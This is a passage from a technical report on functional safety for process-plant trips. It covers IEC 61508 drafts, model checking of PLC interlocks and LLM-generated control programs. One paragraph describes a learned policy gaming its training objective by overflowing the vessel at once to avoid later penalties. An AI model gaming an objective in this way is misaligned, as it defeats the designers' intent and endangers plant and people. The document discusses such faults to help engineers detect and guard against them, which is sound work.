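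**Neural level controller.** The vessel's controller fits ISO/IEC's example of level C, a technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system", even though the trip has its own sensor, logic and valve. To put the controller at level D, the owner would have to show that the trip is good enough whatever the controller does. Without credit for operators, this would require the trip's dangerous failure rate to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is SIL 4. It would be easier to restrict the controller with a conventional program that rejects dangerous inflows. The claimed demand rate would then depend on a program that engineers can check.

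**LLM supervisor.** The supervisor is also at level C, since a bad setpoint can cause a demand. Current LLMs seem to belong in Class III. Their input is free text, so nobody can list the situations they might face, and a plant rarely knows what data the supplier used for training. A hosted LLM also makes the rule on learning hard to meet, because the supplier may replace the model after the plant has tested it. Better prompts do not solve these problems, but restricting the supervisor can reduce their effect. On the vessel, the conventional control system could refuse any setpoint outside 6.0 to 8.0 m and limit how fast the setpoint moves. If the supervisor could change the trip's settings, it would be at level A1.

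It seems sensible to treat an LLM that writes the trip's program as an untrusted tool, and the new edition gives tools of this kind their own annex. The LLM is absent when the trip runs, and its output is ordinary ladder logic or structured text, which engineers can check under Part 3 as they would check a person's code. A strict reading would make the LLM a class III technology at level B1, for which no adequate methods are known, but that seems too strict.

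### The third edition and TS 22440

The draft of Part 1 would make the technology classes part of IEC 61508 itself. Under the scope in IEC (2025), the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate technical specification. It provides no route for class III software.

A note in the draft could mislead buyers. It allows designers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore sell a computer certified to SIL 3 with an LLM installed on it. The certificate would cover the hardware requirements, including those for random failures of the electronics, but not the quality of the LLM's decisions.

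The draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear. The text on BSI's consultation page applies the standard to class I and then names classes II and III in a fragment without a verb, so a reader cannot tell whether the standard covers them. The two drafts also cite different clause numbers in Part 4 for the class definitions. The full draft of Part 3, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), limits its treatment of AI to references to external guidance, according to its foreword. Most of the detail for class II would therefore have to come from TS 22440.

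Voting on Parts 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still listed them as in development after the vote. IEC's public summary of the final Part 1 retains the scope clarification on AI and software technology classes but does not include the rule itself. Designers should treat the rule as a draft until they can read the published clause.

TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a development tool. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the applicable safety standards. Part 3 contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026. BSI reports that AI and functional safety committees are writing the series together. A designer who wants to use the class II route must first confirm that Part 1 has been published,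 because the draft rule relies on its requirements.

The third edition adds Annex H to Part 3, which covers how a team classifies a development tool, controls its versions, and builds confidence in it from its development and history of use. Neither gives much confidence in an LLM, because few users know how the supplier avoided errors in training, and a new version interrupts the history of use. Checking the output therefore matters most. IEC's draft of Part 4 defines direct verification as a check "that does not depend upon any other software tool". An engineer reading the program rung by rung meets this definition, but a second LLM reviewing the first one's code does not.

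### Official guidance and European law

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is advisory, but it describes LLMs as almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions in such environments. Under this guidance, an LLM should not serve as the vessel's trip or decide whether to keep filling during a high-level alarm, but it could choose among setpoints already known to be safe.

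European law applies mainly to products and their suppliers. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Pumps, compressors and mixers are machinery, so a learned protective device for a compressor could fall under this rule. Whether a network with fixed weights has self-evolving behaviour is open to argument, so a supplier would be wise to settle this with the assessing body early.

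The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need outside assessment. These products include pressure equipment, which is common in process plants. AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity are also high-risk. The Act's definition of a safety component is wider than the IEC's concept of a safety function, because it includes components whose failure endangers people or property. An ordinary controller could meet that definition even if the plant has an independent trip.

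Under the 2024 text, the duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for these utilities and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Owners should check the amended Act before planning around any of these dates.

### Faults in data and objectives

A deeper objection to extending IEC 61508 to learned components is that the standard mainly controls mistakes people make when writing specifications and code. A network's code can be correct even when its data or training objective is wrong. The IET considers this a gap that designers must fill with alternative safety arguments.

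The first difficulty is the specification. The vessel's requirement, "close the inlet valve at 9.0 m", can be implemented in one rung of ladder logic and checked with a handful of tests. According to ISO/IEC, the choice of training data and the function that scores errors take the place of a formal specification for a neural network. A reviewer therefore has no individual requirement to trace.

Repairs to a network are also harder to isolate. If a conventional trip mishandles foaming liquid, a programmer can add a condition for foam and test it separately. Adding examples of foam to a network's training set changes weights that the network also uses in other conditions, such as cold start-ups, so retraining may fix the foam problem but make the network perform worse in those conditions.

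Structural tests are much less informative for a learned component than for a conventional program. Running every branch of a conventional program tries each of its decisions at least once. A typical network consists of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, so a single input can execute every line of code, and the resulting 100% coverage is almost no evidence that the network behaves correctly.

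The training objective can be wrong even when the data is good. Suppose a simulator gives the vessel's policy a small penalty at every step and ends the episode when the vessel overflows. If the penalty for overflowing is too low, the policy can score best by making the vessel overflow at once to avoid the later penalties, even though the training program works as written.

### ISO/IEC's reply and its limits

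ISO/IEC extends the safety argument to the data and the training. It divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and processing inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, the team chooses desirable properties, finds methods that establish them, and sets acceptance criteria. The team then combines the criteria into an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

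In the car example, the properties include how well the team can specify the task, how the network performs in unfamiliar conditions, and whether small disturbances change its output. To specify the task, the team records how much data it needs, which weather and roads the data must cover, and how it will split the data between training and testing. Two people label each image independently, and a third labels a random 10% of the images.

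The same approach could work for the runaway trip. Two process engineers would label each recorded or simulated batch, and the team would compare the data with the causes in its HAZOP. If the HAZOP lists a failed cooling pump and the data contain no such case, the team has found a data fault before training. This answers part of the objection well, because it makes missing data as visible as a missing requirement.

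Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508 Part 3. It separates software that is the same in every application, such as mathematical libraries, from the trained model. Most techniques apply to the libraries. ISO/IEC calls coding standards "very difficult" to apply to the model and formal proof "hardly possible" for a whole AI application. Some techniques need to be reinterpreted. For example, a limit on module size becomes a limit on nodes, connections or layers. A few entries are debatable. ISO/IEC considers stateless design inappropriate for AI, but a simple network with fixed weights is stateless, since its output depends only on its present inputs.

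The annex is long but gives limited help with a neural trip. According to its own note, it applies to class I elements, and the trained model usually falls outside that class. The class II examples in Annex B list properties and methods but do not grade the methods by SIL as Part 3 does, so a designer can learn that independent labelling is useful but not whether it is enough for SIL 2. For faulty objectives, ISO/IEC suggests an independent system that checks the reward, but gives no criterion for when the check is good enough.

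Testing could put an upper bound on the network's failure probability, and Annex A accepts probabilistic testing. If a trip handles n independent, realistic demands without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. The trip on the vessel's ordinary loop needed a PFD of 0.005, and demonstrating that would take about 600 tests without a failure. But the sensor, logic and valve already account for 0.0044. If the network's errors had to stay within the remaining 0.0006, the team would need about 5,000 tests without a failure, and would have to repeat them after every retraining. No plant can wait for that many real demands, so nearly all of them would have to come from a simulator.

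## Specifying interlock logic and checking it exhaustively

A conventional trip's program is usually small enough for model checking, in which a computer examines every combination of inputs and memory that can occur. The computer either proves that the inlet valve closes when it should or finds a case in which it does not, so supporting a claim about the trip's logic does not take thousands of random tests. The requirement being checked must be precise, and it usually starts as a table.

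### From a table to a requirement

A cause-and-effect table lists plant conditions in its rows and equipment in its columns. Each cell gives the action that the condition should cause. For the vessel's trip, a process engineer might write:

| Condition | Trip memory | Inlet valve |
|---|---|---|
| Level at or above 9.0 m | Set | Close |
| Operator presses Reset | Clear | |
| Operator presses Start | | Open |

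The inlet valve here is the safety system's own, and the trip memory is the latch that keeps it shut until someone resets it.

The table doesn't specify what happens if an operator presses Start or Reset while the level is high. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, report that incomplete requirements were the most frequent problem in the PLC projects that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, verified. When two conditions conflict, they suggest stating which one takes priority, stating that the two cannot occur together, or writing every relevant signal into each condition. For the vessel, the engineer should state that a high level takes priority over both buttons. The engineer shouldn't declare the conditions incompatible, because an operator can hold Start during an overfill.

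Lopez-Miguel and colleagues consider cause-and-effect tables particularly suitable for logic without memory. For latches and sequences, engineers can use a state machine, a diagram of the system's possible states and the conditions for moving between them.

The main requirement for the vessel is "Whenever the level is high, the valve is closed at the end of the scan." The last phrase matters because the PLC sends its outputs only after it has run the whole program. If a rung opens the valve in memory and a later rung closes it again, the real valve never moves.

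Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of states. If each step is one complete scan, the requirement becomes

G (High → ¬Valve)

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". High is true when the level is at or above 9.0 m or when the sensor's LEVEL_OK signal is missing, and Valve is true when the program commands the valve to open. Linear temporal logic, which describes what happens along each possible run, also has the operators X (in the next scan), F (eventually) and U (until). Computation tree logic can also state that a certain kind of run exists. For example, EF Valve means that in at least one run the program eventually commands the valve to open. Checking this is useful because a program that never opens the valve satisfies the main requirement.

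### Checking every case

Suppose a programmer controls the valve with one rung, written here as an assignment:

```
Valve := Start OR (Valve AND NOT High)
```

Pressing Start opens the valve, and the rung keeps it open until the level is high. The rung passes the obvious test of pressing Start, releasing it and waiting for the level to rise.

A model checker needs the program's memory variables, their initial values and the rule for getting from one scan to the next. It lets each input take any value in every scan, since it cannot know what the plant or the operator will do. With one memory variable and two inputs, there are eight cases:

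| Valve before | Start | High | Valve after | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | No | Closed | Met |
| Closed | No | Yes | Closed | Met |
| Closed | Yes | No | Open | Met |
| Closed | Yes | Yes | Open | **Violated** |
| Open | No | No | Open | Met |
| Open | No | Yes | Closed | Met |
| Open | Yes | No | Open | Met |
| Open | Yes | Yes | Open | **Violated** |

The checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads from start-up to a violation. Here, the closed valve opens in a single scan when Start and High are both true. The vessel can therefore overfill if an operator holds Start or the button jams.

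The repair uses the trip memory and a second rung:

```
Trip  := High OR (Trip AND NOT Reset)
Valve := (Start OR Valve) AND NOT Trip
```

The checker starts with the valve closed and no trip. It applies all eight combinations of Start, High and Reset, records any new states, and repeats this from each of them until no new state appears. It finds only three states: closed without a trip, open without a trip, and closed with a trip. With eight input combinations for each, there are 24 cases. Whenever High is true, the first rung sets Trip and the second closes the valve. These cases cover every state the program can reach, so the requirement holds however long the program runs.

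A small change can undo the repair:

```
Trip := (Trip OR High) AND NOT Reset
```

This looks almost the same, but Reset now takes priority over High. If the level is high while someone holds Reset, Trip stays false and an open valve stays open. A jammed reset button would disable the trip without any sign of trouble. A programmer can make this mistake by choosing a standard latch block in which reset has priority. *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers* (Salari, Enoiu and colleagues) describes a train-brake program whose latches have this priority. Reset priority is safe for a latch that holds permission to run, but not for one that holds a trip.

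The order of the rungs matters too. If the valve rung comes first, it uses the value of Trip from the previous scan, so the valve closes one scan late and the checker reports a violation. With a scan of 0.1 seconds, the level rises by less than 0.2 mm in that time, which is harmless. The engineer could relax the requirement so that the valve need only be closed by the second consecutive scan with a high level:

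G ((High ∧ X High) → X ¬Valve)

The swapped program satisfies this. Restoring the original order is still better, because doing so has no drawbacks and one-scan delays can add up in a long program.

### State explosion

Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, and a 16-bit number, such as a level reading, multiplies it by 65,536. Two such readings give more than four billion combinations. This growth is called state explosion, and most research on model checking aims to limit it.

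One remedy, called cone of influence reduction, is to delete everything that cannot affect whether the requirement holds, such as the code for an indicator lamp. This does not change the result of the check.

Variable abstraction goes further by replacing a calculated value with an arbitrary one. If 2,000 lines of sequence logic determine Start, for example, the checker can ignore them and let Start take any value. If the valve always closes in this check, it also closes in the full program, because the check covers every value of Start that the program can produce. If the check fails, the counterexample may use a value that the sequence never produces. In that case, the engineer has to restore some of the code and try again.

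Symbolic model checkers avoid listing states one by one. Many store whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no functions. These work well for interlocks but poorly for programs with many timers and counters. A bounded model checker instead writes out a fixed number of scans as one large formula and uses a solver to check whether any inputs lead to a violation. This finds faults quickly, but a pass rules out violations only within those scans. If a fault appears after a ten-minute timer runs out and each scan takes 0.1 seconds, the check must cover 6,000 scans to find it.

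The k-induction method removes this limit. It proves that the first k scans are free of violations and that any k consecutive violation-free scans are followed by another. For the repaired vessel program, k = 1 is enough, because a high level closes the valve whatever the previous state was. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) applied k-induction to PLC programs. On programs with timers, the tool was 400 to 2,000 times faster than the decision-diagram method of an established checker, nuXmv, and completed some proofs that nuXmv could not finish in 120 seconds. The programs were small, with at most eight timer variables, so the result does not yet show an advantage on large plants.

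### PLCverif

CERN has more than a thousand PLCs, which control cryogenics, vacuum and other systems. In 2013 it began developing PLCverif, a tool that lets PLC programmers use model checking without learning temporal logic. The current version, which has been open source since September 2020, works in five steps, described by Darvas, Blanco and Molnár, in *PLCverif Re-engineered*:

1. It translates the PLC program into an intermediate model, a network of program locations connected by transitions. Each transition can have a condition and an assignment. An IF statement, for example, becomes two transitions, one for each outcome.
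2. The user writes an assertion in the code or fills the gaps in an English sentence. One pattern requires a second expression to be true at the end of a cycle whenever the first one is. For the vessel, the user would enter High and NOT Valve.
3. The tool removes parts of the model that do not affect the requirement.
4. It translates the rest for one of four model checkers: NuSMV, nuXmv, Theta or CBMC. CBMC is a bounded checker.
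5. It turns the result into a report, normally with a counterexample if the requirement fails.

The intermediate model saves work because developers write each reduction once and can use it with several PLC languages and solvers. Users can also load the values from a counterexample into a simulator or a real PLC to confirm the fault, as Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez explain in *PLCverif*.

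PLCverif does not read ladder logic, so CERN's engineers have first exported ladder programs to a Siemens text language. The tool by Dantas and colleagues accepts ladder diagrams directly.

### Results at CERN

The first two cases below come from *Applying model checking to industrial-sized PLC programs* (Fernández Adiego, Darvas and colleagues, 2015), and the third from the paper on the re-engineered PLCverif.

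| System | Program | Requirements | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off device block | 600 lines | 52 | 6.1 s for one example | 11 violated |
| Liquid nitrogen store | 17,500 lines | About 30 | 4.5 s for one example | All proved |
| Magnet test interlock | About 10,000 lines | 163 | About 4 hours for all | 17 issues |

The on-off block controls devices such as valves, heaters and motors in many CERN installations. In the example, the device's output should stay the same because the device is under local control, no interlock is active and there is no valid command to change the output. Reduction cut the model from about 10²¹⁸ potential states to 10²⁶. nuXmv found a violation, which the team reproduced on a real PLC. CERN had already tested the block well, yet 11 requirements failed. Four failures led to changes in the program, and the other seven came from incomplete or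 incorrect specifications.

The nitrogen store, part of the cooling system for the Large Hadron Collider, is the closest of these cases to a process plant. Its model had 31,402 variables and about 10³¹⁹⁸⁵ potential states. The team reduced the work by relying on the specifications of library blocks, which it verified separately. One requirement was that a heater must receive a request to switch off whenever its tank's sequence is in the Stop step. Variable abstraction reduced the model to 32 variables for this requirement, and preparing the model took 50 seconds. Verification succeeded because each requirement was simple and concerned a small part of the program.

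CERN has also checked safety systems for superconducting magnet tests, which involve high currents and very cold fluids. *Formal verification of industrial control systems* (Darvas, 2016), a set of slides, lists 14 issues that the team found in one early system before it entered service. Four were misunderstandings of the requirements, and six were problems that CERN's own testing could not have found. This is unusually direct evidence that model checking can find problems that testing misses, although the slides don't describe the tests.

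The interlock in the table belongs to a later test facility, built with the German laboratory GSI. It has about 120 inputs and 80 outputs. PLCverif checked the key safety functions in less than 15 minutes. Some of the 17 issues were critical flaws in the fail-safe logic. The solver did not find all 17, because engineers noticed some while writing the requirements or during later code reviews. Writing a requirement precisely enough for a computer to check is a good way to find mistakes.

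Some programs remain difficult to check exhaustively. The personnel protection system for CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron uses one general program with too many configuration settings to test in every combination. By 2019 the team had verified all but one of its modules. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) reports that the work improved the specification and corrected faults before commissioning.

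These results come from the organisation that developed the tool, and none of the studies measured how many faults an equally careful manual review would have found. The results do show that the method can handle real programs of useful size. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues write in *Working Together for Safer Systems* that formal verification is still not common practice in the process industry, mainly because it is complex and needs specialists.

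### Function block diagrams

Many safety programs use function block diagrams, in which lines connect boxes for logic, latches and timers. Li, Qeriqi and colleagues worked with the certification company DNV GL on a translator for these diagrams, described in *Automatic Translation of FBD-PLC-programs to NuSMV*. It puts the diagram and its specification, a truth table, into one model and checks that their outputs always agree. They wrote a new translator because a certifier needs a tool simple enough to check. The translator handled only yes-or-no logic.

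Salari and colleagues worked with more varied programs, 13 units from a train's brake control system. They translated each diagram into Python and used a verifier called Nagini to prove that the code met a written contract. Nagini derives logical conditions from the code and passes them to a solver to prove, whereas a model checker explores states. Each unit took 21.5 to 32.2 seconds, quick enough to repeat after every program change.

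The proofs cover the full diagram logic of only six units. Six others were partly simplified, and the largest, with 58 blocks, was represented only by an abstract version of its requirements. The timer model printed in the paper has no clock, and its output comes on as soon as its input does, so a proof based on this model can't show that a three-second delay lasts three seconds. The engineers had to write much of each contract by hand, although an LLM drafted parts of it.

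### Comparison with testing and simulation

A tester chooses some inputs and checks the output. With a model checker, the engineer specifies a forbidden output, and the computer searches for inputs that produce it. Testing every input combination is impractical even for a medium-sized interlock. If all 120 inputs of the magnet test system were on-off signals, a single scan would have about 10³⁶ possible input combinations. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take far longer than the age of the universe. Simulation has the same limit, because each run follows only one sequence of events.

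Testing covers parts of the system that a logic model leaves out. When a technician raises the level signal and watches the inlet valve, the test involves the compiled program, the PLC, the wiring and the valve. It would reveal a valve that opens when it should close, which a proof about the rungs could not. A simulator that includes the plant can also show whether the level stops rising in time. The methods therefore work best together, and a counterexample from the model checker makes a good test case. Fernández Adiego and colleagues conclude that model checking cannot be the sole basis for certifying a system.

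### What a pass leaves open

The repaired vessel program still has a weakness. If someone holds Start and presses Reset after the level has fallen, the valve reopens in the same scan. Many plants would want a fresh press of Start first, but the program passes the check because nobody wrote that requirement.

A wrong requirement can also make a good program fail the check. Dantas and colleagues checked a program that runs motor A, waits for a timer, then stops A and starts B. They required that A and B never run together and that B never run without A. Their tool found a violation of the second requirement in 118 milliseconds, and they describe it as a real safety defect. But together the two requirements forbid B from ever running, which defeats the program's purpose. The requirements need correcting before anyone changes the code.

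The proof for the vessel concerns the signal High rather than the actual liquid level, so it does not cover a transmitter that sticks at a low reading. Engineers can model such failures. For a trip with three sensors, they could let one sensor take any value while the other two read correctly, then check that the valve still closes. In their 2017 paper on PLC model checking, Darvas and colleagues warn that assuming sensors never fail can hide real problems, while letting everything fail at once produces useless counterexamples.

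A model checker analyses the source code using assumed rules about how the language behaves. PLC languages have no mathematically precise definition, so tool developers have to establish some of these rules by experiment. If the plant's compiler follows different rules, the proof does not apply to the program that runs. The proof also does not cover hardware faults such as damaged memory or an output relay that has welded shut.

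Siemens also supplies blocks whose code users cannot see. To verify a personnel access system for GSI, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wrote their own version of one such block, which monitors feedback signals. They compared it with simulations of the original in six scenarios of 25 cycles each. The two versions agreed in all six but could still differ in others.

**Faults in the verification tool.** The common model checkers have not been formally verified. Vacuous verification is an especially misleading error, in which a requirement passes because the model leaves out the relevant behaviour. An earlier tool from the ESBMC-PLC+ group ignored the timer and button-detection blocks in a traffic light program. The orange light never came on in its model, so any rule against the light being on at the wrong time would have passed. Also checking that the light can come on, as EF Valve does for the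 vessel, would have exposed the error.

The logic model leaves out the plant's dynamics. In the model, "the valve is closed" means that the program has commanded it to close. The valve may take 30 seconds to close, and the level keeps rising until it does. The vessel's ten-minute margin easily covers this delay. A reactor is harder to verify because its temperature may keep rising after the feed has stopped. To prove that the temperature stays within its limit, engineers must add equations for the reaction and the cooling.

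If the model leaves out the plant, the proof holds for any sequence of readings, including ones that no one expected. But the check can also raise false alarms, such as a counterexample in which the low-level and high-level switches are both on. A plant model can rule these out, but an inaccurate one may also rule out a real fault.

### Interlocks and learned controllers

Model checking works for interlocks partly because most of a program does not affect any one output. The nitrogen program shrank from 31,402 variables to 32 for this reason. In a typical neural network, every input and almost every weight affects the output, so there is little to remove. The network's arithmetic is a bigger obstacle than the number of input combinations. Ten 16-bit readings have about 10⁴⁸ combinations, roughly as many as the potential states of the reduced nitrogen model, but that model consisted mostly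 of simple logic, whereas a network combines its readings through thousands of multiplications and additions. Proving limits on a network's output therefore requires different methods. CERN's plans for formal verification include control systems with neural networks, according to *Application of formal methods to critical control systems at CERN* (Fernández Adiego, 2025).

Cyclic execution applies more easily, at least to a neural policy with fixed weights, which works much like a slow PLC. An LLM supervisor is less regular because its response time and answers vary.

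A learned controller also lacks a complete specification. Once someone has settled the priorities, the interlock's table gives the correct valve position in every case, but there is no similar table of the best inflow for every combination of level and demand. A plant that had one would have little need to train a controller. Engineers can still specify limits, such as a maximum setpoint.

They can also use model checking without analysing the learned controller. Suppose the controller's command to open the safety valve replaces the Start button in the repaired program. The checker has already tried every value of Start in every scan, so the proof holds for any controller, including one that is badly trained or later retrained. The controller must not be able to change High, Trip or the program. It should not control Reset either. If it did, the valve would still close at a high level, but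 the controller could clear the trip as soon as the level fell, before anyone had found the cause.

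## Having a language model write the control program

A plant can use an LLM to write its control program without using the LLM during operation. The PLC then runs fixed code, which engineers can compile, test and model-check like any other program. They also have days or weeks to find a mistake before the program controls anything, whereas a bad setpoint from an LLM supervisor may take effect within minutes.

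### From requirement to download

For the vessel's trip, the work could go as follows:

1. An engineer writes the requirement and lists the inputs and outputs, with the meaning of each signal. Timers need particular care. Salari and colleagues describe two kinds in industrial code, one that restarts if its input drops out briefly and one that carries on counting. If an alarm needs five scans of high level and the signal drops out during the third, the first kind sounds the alarm at the eighth scan and the second at the sixth.
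2. The LLM writes the program, usually in structured text. In *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs* (2024), models managed simple state machines but had difficulty with ladder diagrams.
3. A compiler checks the syntax, data types and signal names. A script returns any error messages to the LLM, which gets a limited number of attempts to correct them.
4. A model checker compares the program with the formal requirements. If the LLM has used a latch in which Reset takes priority, for example, the checker returns a counterexample.
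5. The script adds the counterexample to the prompt, and the LLM revises the program. Steps 3 and 4 then start again from the beginning, because a repair can break something that worked before.
6. An engineer reviews both the program and the requirements.
7. The engineer downloads exactly the version that passed and tests it with the real sensor and valve.

### The first systems

Fakih and colleagues published LLM4PLC, the first well-known system of this kind, in 2024. It combines a fine-tuned LLM with a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, and a user guides the repairs. The pipeline raised the programs' pass rate from 47% to 72%, according to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

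The model checker in LLM4PLC examines a model of the planned logic rather than the final program. The LLM writes the two separately, so the program can differ from the plan that passed.

Agents4PLC, which appeared later in 2024, closes this gap by deriving the checker's model from the code. It divides example retrieval, planning, coding, debugging and validation among several LLM agents, and it uses PLCverif for the formal check.

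### What passing programs still got wrong

Compiling is a weak test of whether a control program works. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight LLMs 301 small PLC tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Across four ways of using the models, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. The most common faults were in output updates, arithmetic and timing.

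One program was meant to shift four bits one place along a row each time an input switched on. It updated them in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote all four. A later reset hid the error, and the final outputs were correct. Chen and colleagues calculated that a tester who checked only the last scan would have missed 98 of 157 such failures.

Formal checks are stricter, but a reported pass does not always mean that a program satisfies every property. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, tested four systems with seven LLMs on the 117 tasks from Agents4PLC. Their own system, SemaPLC, adds a checklist review and tests on a running PLC program. Of its programs, 99.2% compiled and 72.6% passed the formal check, compared with 63.9% for Agents4PLC. But a program passed if it satisfied at least 80% of its properties. A trip program with ten properties could therefore pass while violating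 two, including the one that requires the valve to close.

The measure can also be too harsh, since Tu and colleagues counted every inconclusive result as a failure. In a separate set of SemaPLC's programs, the checks on all 174 properties of programs with on-delay timers were inconclusive, mostly because the tools could not translate them. Other tools, such as the one by Dantas and colleagues, can check small programs with timers.

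*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead ran generated programs against simulated equipment. Its 100 tasks involve moving machinery and handling parts in factories. The table compares the two studies' results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The remaining system, AutoPLC, retrieves examples for a particular PLC brand and uses compiler messages to repair code.

| GPT-5.5 used with | Passed the formal check (Tu and colleagues) | Completed the simulated task (Kim and colleagues) |
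|---|---|---|
| No added tools | 71.8% | 61.1% |
| LLM4PLC | 44.4% | 57.9% |
| Agents4PLC | 78.6% | 52.9% |
| AutoPLC | 79.5% | 63.0% |
| SemaPLC | 82.1% | 55.4% |

Three of the four systems improved the formal results, but none clearly improved the simulated ones. Kim and colleagues used adapted versions of the systems with limited computing time, and the verification of Agents4PLC's programs timed out on 69 of 100 tasks, so the second column is not a fair test of formal verification. On the 11 tasks where Agents4PLC's programs satisfied all the properties, the programs succeeded in 37 of 40 runs and broke no safety rule, but those tasks may have been easier.

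Task difficulty affected the results more than the choice of system. Without added tools, GPT-5.5 completed 84% of runs on easy tasks but 25% on hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. On the hard motion tasks, 65% of the runs broke a safety rule.

One of Tu and colleagues' examples, a controller in a coking refinery, is closer to a process plant. The controller should use a value of 500 when flow is low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter fails, and the transmitter fault takes priority if both occur. The Agents4PLC program compiled, but a later line replaced 2,500 with 500 when both conditions held. An early SemaPLC version used 2,500 for low flow as well as for the fault. A test on the running program exposed this error, and the LLM corrected it.

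When SemaPLC used its full set of checks with one of the cheaper LLMs, 24% of the output comparisons across 65 plant sections still showed a wrong value. Most of these errors occurred in scenarios where a measurement had passed its limit, which is when interlocks have to work.

### Industrial use

ABB, a large supplier of control systems, has tested an LLM on the documents that process engineers use. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a control narrative (a prose description of how a plant section should behave) into a function block diagram. The LLM mainly selects and connects blocks from a tested library, which gives it fewer chances to make mistakes than writing code from scratch.

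They tested it with GPT-5 on 65 sections of ten synthetic narratives, covering plants such as a refinery, a paper mill and a desalination intake. It chose the right control strategy every time, made 98.6% of the strategy's connections correctly, and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly. For the other five, it missed the value or made one up. A wrong alarm limit could remove a layer of protection that the risk analysis assumes is in place, so someone still has to check every limit.

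The scores leave out the Boolean logic that links interlocks, because engineers can write it in many valid ways. Koziolek and colleagues also did not run the diagrams against a simulated plant, so this logic, the part of the program that matters most for safety, has no measured error rate.

Koziolek and colleagues estimate that the system saves 94 to 96% of the labour, excluding the time to check that the logic is right, a median of 43 minutes per section. Including that review in both the manual and the automated totals reduces the saving to 63 to 72%. ABB has also tried the system on commercial projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt works. Koziolek and colleagues report similar quality there for simple, self-contained sections but give no figures.

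The robot maker KUKA uses SemaPLC in its engineering software. PLC development time fell by an average of 45%, according to internal project reports. Tu and colleagues do not report how many faults were found during commissioning, so it is unclear whether the programs were as good.

### When the program and the check share a mistake

An LLM can write the formal properties as well as the program. This saves specialist work, but if the LLM misreads a requirement, it may make the same mistake in both, and the program then passes verification.

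Kim and colleagues documented such a case. A gripper had to release a part onto a receiver, and an input called X22 confirmed that the receiver had the part. The LLM treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready. Its program waited for X22 before opening the gripper, and the properties it wrote required this order. The program passed the model check, but in the simulator the gripper never opened, because X22 could come on only after the release.

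Checking that the gripper can open at all would not have helped, because the model checker let X22 take any value and would have found a run in which X22 was on and the gripper opened. Showing that this run is impossible requires a model of the equipment.

On the vessel, the same kind of mistake could be dangerous. The signal LEVEL_OK is on while the level is below the limit. If an LLM misread it as a high-level alarm, it might write a program that closes the valve when LEVEL_OK is on and allows it to open when LEVEL_OK is off. The program would pass a check against a property based on the same misreading, but it would allow filling when the vessel was full or the sensor's cable was cut.

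### Making the check independent

The hazard analysis is the best source for the properties. The HAZOP lists too much inflow as a cause of overflow, and a process engineer turns this into the property "whenever the level is high, the valve is closed". The engineer should write the property before seeing the program and take the meaning of each signal from the instrument list.

A second LLM is a weak substitute for a second person because it may have learned from text similar to the first LLM's, and it reads the same ambiguous requirement. Using the same LLM in a separate conversation is weaker still. Chen and colleagues had models write tests before any program existed. Of the 138 test suites they could fully evaluate, only 75 accepted the correct reference program. Using such tests to pick one of five programs, after compiler repairs, still raised the success rate from 81.7% to 83.3%.

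People also make mistakes when they write properties. PLC engineers who audited the 117 Agents4PLC tasks for Tu and colleagues found defects in the checks for 43 of them. The eventual corrections fixed wrong constants, contradictions and statements that were always true.

Mutation testing can expose properties that are too weak. An engineer makes a small, deliberate fault in a correct program and sees whether the check fails. For example, the correct program for the vessel contains

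```
Trip := High OR (Trip AND NOT Reset)
```

and the engineer could shorten this to

```
Trip := High
```

The valve still closes whenever the level is high, so the main requirement passes. But the program no longer stores the trip, so pressing Start after the level falls reopens the valve without a reset. To catch this fault, the engineer needs another property requiring the valve to stay closed after a trip until someone presses Reset. When Chen and colleagues made changes of this kind, the LLM-written suites that had accepted the reference program caught 99 of the 135 changes.

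Mutation testing does not reveal a misreading shared by the program and the properties. If both treat LEVEL_OK as an alarm, the properties may catch every small change to the program even though the program is wrong. Finding that mistake requires an independent reading of the requirement, a plant simulation or a test with the real sensor.

### Rules for software tools

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sorts development tools by the damage a fault in them could do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that contributes to the running program. A T2 tool, such as a model checker, can fail to reveal a fault in the program but cannot introduce one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce faults into the program.

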